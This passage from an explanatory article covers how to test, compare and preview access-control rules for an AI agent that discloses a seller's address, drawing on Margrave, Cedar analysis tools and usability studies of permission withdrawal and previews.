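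The seller then has to find out what caused each error. If the agent gave an address to a buyer who had only written "confirmed for nine!", the stored rule may be missing the words "I have confirmed". If the rule is correct, the app may have recorded the buyer's message as the seller's confirmation.

A test should separately count the requests that the agent passes to the user. If the rules make the agent ask about all 20 requests, the agent makes no errors itself, but the user still can. In Yan's study, many actions that users hadn't requested went ahead because users approved them when the agent asked.

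*A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) similarly compared the policies people ideally wanted for physical access to offices with the ones they created.

After correcting the rules, the seller needs new requests to measure the error rate, because the corrections were made to fit the old requests. The old requests are still useful for checking that a later change to the rules, the tools or the model hasn't brought back an error. If a language model judges the requests, it should judge each one several times, since its answers can vary.

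### No errors in 30 cases

Suppose the corrected rules face 30 new requests that the user would refuse, and they refuse all of them. If the true rate of wrong disclosures is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰.

An agent that wrongly gives out the address in 9.5% of the requests it should refuse still has a 5% chance of handling 30 such test cases without an error (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing this test therefore only rules out error rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 error-free cases.

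Only requests the user would refuse count towards this limit. If the 30 requests included 12 that the user would grant, the other 18 would rule out only wrong-disclosure rates above about 15%. The 25% error rate in the first test is also very uncertain, since three errors in twelve are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%.

Thirty messages from one persistent buyer, or 30 runs of the same request, are not 30 independent cases. Hand-picked difficult cases are good for finding faults, but they don't show how often errors will occur in ordinary use.

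### Comparing two versions of a rule

When a program enforces the rules, other software can analyse every possible request instead of a sample. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, which does this for policies written in XACML. The paper gives the example of a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the change affected.

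Margrave's change-impact analysis compares two versions of a policy and finds every kind of request whose outcome differs. It turns each version into a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no facts with a decision at the end of each path. It then merges the two diagrams so each path ends in a pair of decisions, such as "Deny before, Permit now".

Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs*, a tutorial for Margrave, applies the tool to a policy on students' grades. The new version should let teaching assistants handle internal grades but not external ones, which are the faculty's responsibility. Margrave finds eight changes, all granting new access, and four involve external grades. A careful reader can spot the mistake even if nobody has written a formal requirement about grades.

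For the keyboard sale, suppose the seller wants couriers to have the street address as well as confirmed buyers. The app stores this as permission for "everyone involved in the sale", a group that also contains buyers whose pickup the seller hasn't confirmed. The following query, in simplified notation, finds every kind of recipient that the new version admits and the old one didn't:

```text
diff     = compare-policies(old, new)
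admitted = avc-or(restrict-cmp-to(diff, Deny -> Permit),
                  restrict-cmp-to(diff, NotApplicable -> Permit))
address  = avc-and(admitted, make-avc(data, street-address))
answer   = get-present-attrValues(address, recipient)

Result:    courier, unconfirmed-buyer
```

The first line compares the versions. The next two steps select the requests that only the new version permits, then narrow them to those for the street address. The last line lists the recipients named in those requests. The seller expected "courier", but "unconfirmed-buyer" is a mistake.

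Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on the policy of a real program for managing academic conferences. The policy involved 50 yes-or-no facts, and Margrave compared two versions of it in two milliseconds once both were loaded. But Margrave handled only part of XACML and left out complex conditions, which is why the query treats "unconfirmed buyer" as a kind of recipient. Fisler and colleagues considered the raw output unsuitable for ordinary users.

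Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for a case satisfying a formula or proves that none exists. Cedar's command-line tool can check whether the old rules already allowed everything the new ones allow:

```text
cedar symcc --principal-type Agent \
  --action 'Action::"disclose"' --resource-type Data \
  --schema sale.cedarschema \
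  implies --policies1 new.cedar --policies2 old.cedar
```

If the new rules admit anyone else, the tool prints one counterexample, such as a request from an unconfirmed buyer. A developer can find every other kind of recipient by adding that kind to the old rules and repeating the check until no more appear. The tool ignores policy templates, which have blanks for details such as a buyer's name, so a check that finds no counterexample doesn't cover buyers' permissions the app creates from templates.

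*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proved that five such analyses neither miss a difference nor report a false one, assuming the solver is correct. In tests on eight sample applications, a typical query took less than 60 milliseconds in total, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three applications.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that classifies a change to the rules as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each version allows something the other blocks. If the seller meant only to tighten a rule, this result shows that the new version also allows something the old one blocked. In AWS's example, a developer splits one photo-sharing rule into three for readability, and the tool shows that owners can no longer see their private photos.

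These comparisons show what has changed, but not whether the user wants the change. They can't reveal a mistake that both versions contain. They also depend on the app's labels and miss paraphrases of the address. Samples are therefore still necessary, and change-impact analysis can help produce them. Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, use it to generate test requests because writing them by hand is tedious and often misses some of a policy's behaviour. The user would still have to label the generated requests.

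### Choosing examples for a preview

Few sellers will run a solver, but an app can show them some of the cases the solver finds. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a later set of slides about the tool, lists "prefer examples to proofs" among its principles. A preview applies this principle before the user saves a rule, by showing what the rule would do with particular requests.

A badly chosen preview tells the user almost nothing. The table shows three ways to read "only after I have confirmed the pickup":

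| Example in the preview | The user must confirm this buyer's pickup | Anyone may confirm this buyer's pickup | Any buyer qualifies once the user has confirmed one pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks after the user has confirmed his pickup | address | address | address |
| An advertiser asks | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Dev writes "confirmed!" before the user has confirmed anyone | neighbourhood | **address** | neighbourhood |
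| Dev asks after the user has confirmed only Ben | neighbourhood | neighbourhood | **address** |

A preview with only Ben and the advertiser looks reassuring, but it fits all three readings. The two examples with Dev separate them.

Tonni (2026) found in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* that uninformative previews are easy to create by accident. The paper considers rules about when an assistant may reuse something it remembers, such as the purchase of a desk for a temporary workspace. For a one-off purchase, the rule editor allows six rules, and a preview shows one use that the chosen rule permits and one that it blocks. Under the rule the paper takes as intended, there are 39 such previews. In 36 of them, all six rules would block the blocked example, so that example eliminates none of the rules. On average, 3.2 of the six rules fit the preview.

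Three well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule. When some permissions depend on others, a fixed set needs six or nine examples. If there is room for only one more example, it should address what the user is worried about, because the example that eliminates the most possible rules may leave that question open.

In a pilot, 20 people chose a rule about the desk, saw one of the uninformative previews and predicted what their rule would do in two new cases. Ten were wrong or unsure at least once. None of these ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, while nine of the other ten did. The participants were friends and classmates of the researchers and typically finished in 41 seconds. The pilot shows that people can misunderstand a rule they have just chosen, but it doesn't show whether a better preview would help, because nobody saw one.

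*Oops, I Did it Again* provides some evidence that it would. In one task, Facebook users had to share party photos with friends and classmates but hide them from colleagues. When the settings were ambiguous, the software warned some participants and showed them who would get access. One group could only view the warning, while another could also allow or deny those people access on the spot.

| Interface | Correct settings at the end |
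|---|---|
| Ordinary Facebook settings | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Warning with the affected people | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| The same people, with a choice to allow or deny | 8 of 9 (89%) |

Four of the seven people who saw only the warning changed nothing, and one replaced correct settings with wrong ones. The groups were small, but the advantage of offering a choice was statistically significant. Offering a choice made little difference on another task, where the choice didn't address the participants' mistake.

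A second experiment, with 40 people, tested a diagram of overlapping circles for friends, classmates and colleagues against Facebook's settings page. On the party task, 90% of those using the diagram chose the right settings, compared with 40% of those using Facebook's page. The diagram also helped when participants had to share photos only with colleagues (70% against 20%), but on that task it had the advantage of starting with everyone denied access. It made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

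A selling app should therefore put the choice next to the example. Under "Dev, whose pickup you haven't confirmed, would get your street address", the seller needs a button that stops the agent from sharing the address.

### Exceptions and overlapping permissions

A correct rule can become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose Ben is ill, and the seller lets the agent give the seller's address to Ben's brother. If the exception never expires, the brother can still get the address next year, when the seller has moved. An exception should expire on a date or after an event, such as the end of the sale, and the app should list any exceptions that are still active.

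Even when a user remembers to withdraw a permission, the product may not allow it. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner could not withdraw access to a folder within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. They also cite a 2026 survey by Zhang and Wang, which found missing or deceptive withdrawal options among 18 web agents. Six of the research systems Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw permissions, but two of those allow it only between sessions.

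Withdrawing a permission can also have no effect if another permission covers the same request, as Sharma and Grossman acknowledge for AC4A. Suppose the seller first lets Ben have the address and later adds a rule that lets all confirmed buyers have it. If the seller then deletes Ben's permission, he can still get the address while his pickup is confirmed.

The app should therefore test a withdrawal by running Ben's request again. It can also compare the old and new rules with a tool, and if the tool reports "equivalent", the withdrawal had no effect. In Cedar, a `forbid` policy that names Ben would block him whatever other permissions remain, but the seller would have to delete it before Ben could collect anything else.

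### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Changing a rule stops future disclosures, but copies of the information may remain in several places:

| What remains | What the user or app can do |
|---|---|
| An old session that still has the permission | close the session and delete it |
| The address in the agent's memory or a reply template | delete it there too |
| Past approvals that the agent learns from | delete them or mark them as withdrawn |
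| The address in a courier's account | delete the account or ask the company to erase the address |
| The message on Ben's phone | ask Ben to delete it, without being able to check |

The user's memory is a poor guide to which past disclosures need cleaning up. *Temporal Drift in Privacy Recall* (2025) gives the example of someone who shared photos with friends and, six months later, confidently remembers sharing them with friends of friends. That mistake may lead them to share the photos too widely next time. A log of what the agent sent, to whom and when would give the user a reliable list to check.

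People seem keen to have help revising earlier disclosure decisions. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed storyboards of nine imaginary privacy agents to 116 people in the United States. The three agents that participants ranked highest all dealt with information the user had already shared. One of them would regularly ask whether the user's preferences had changed and then, as far as possible, adjust the data that apps already held.

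The participants judged storyboards, so their answers show demand for such agents but not whether the agents would work. Such an agent would need access to much of what the user has ever shared, so it would need strict disclosure rules of its own. It could remove an old listing or ask a courier company to erase an address, but if the seller had given Ben the door code, the only reliable remedy would be to change the code.
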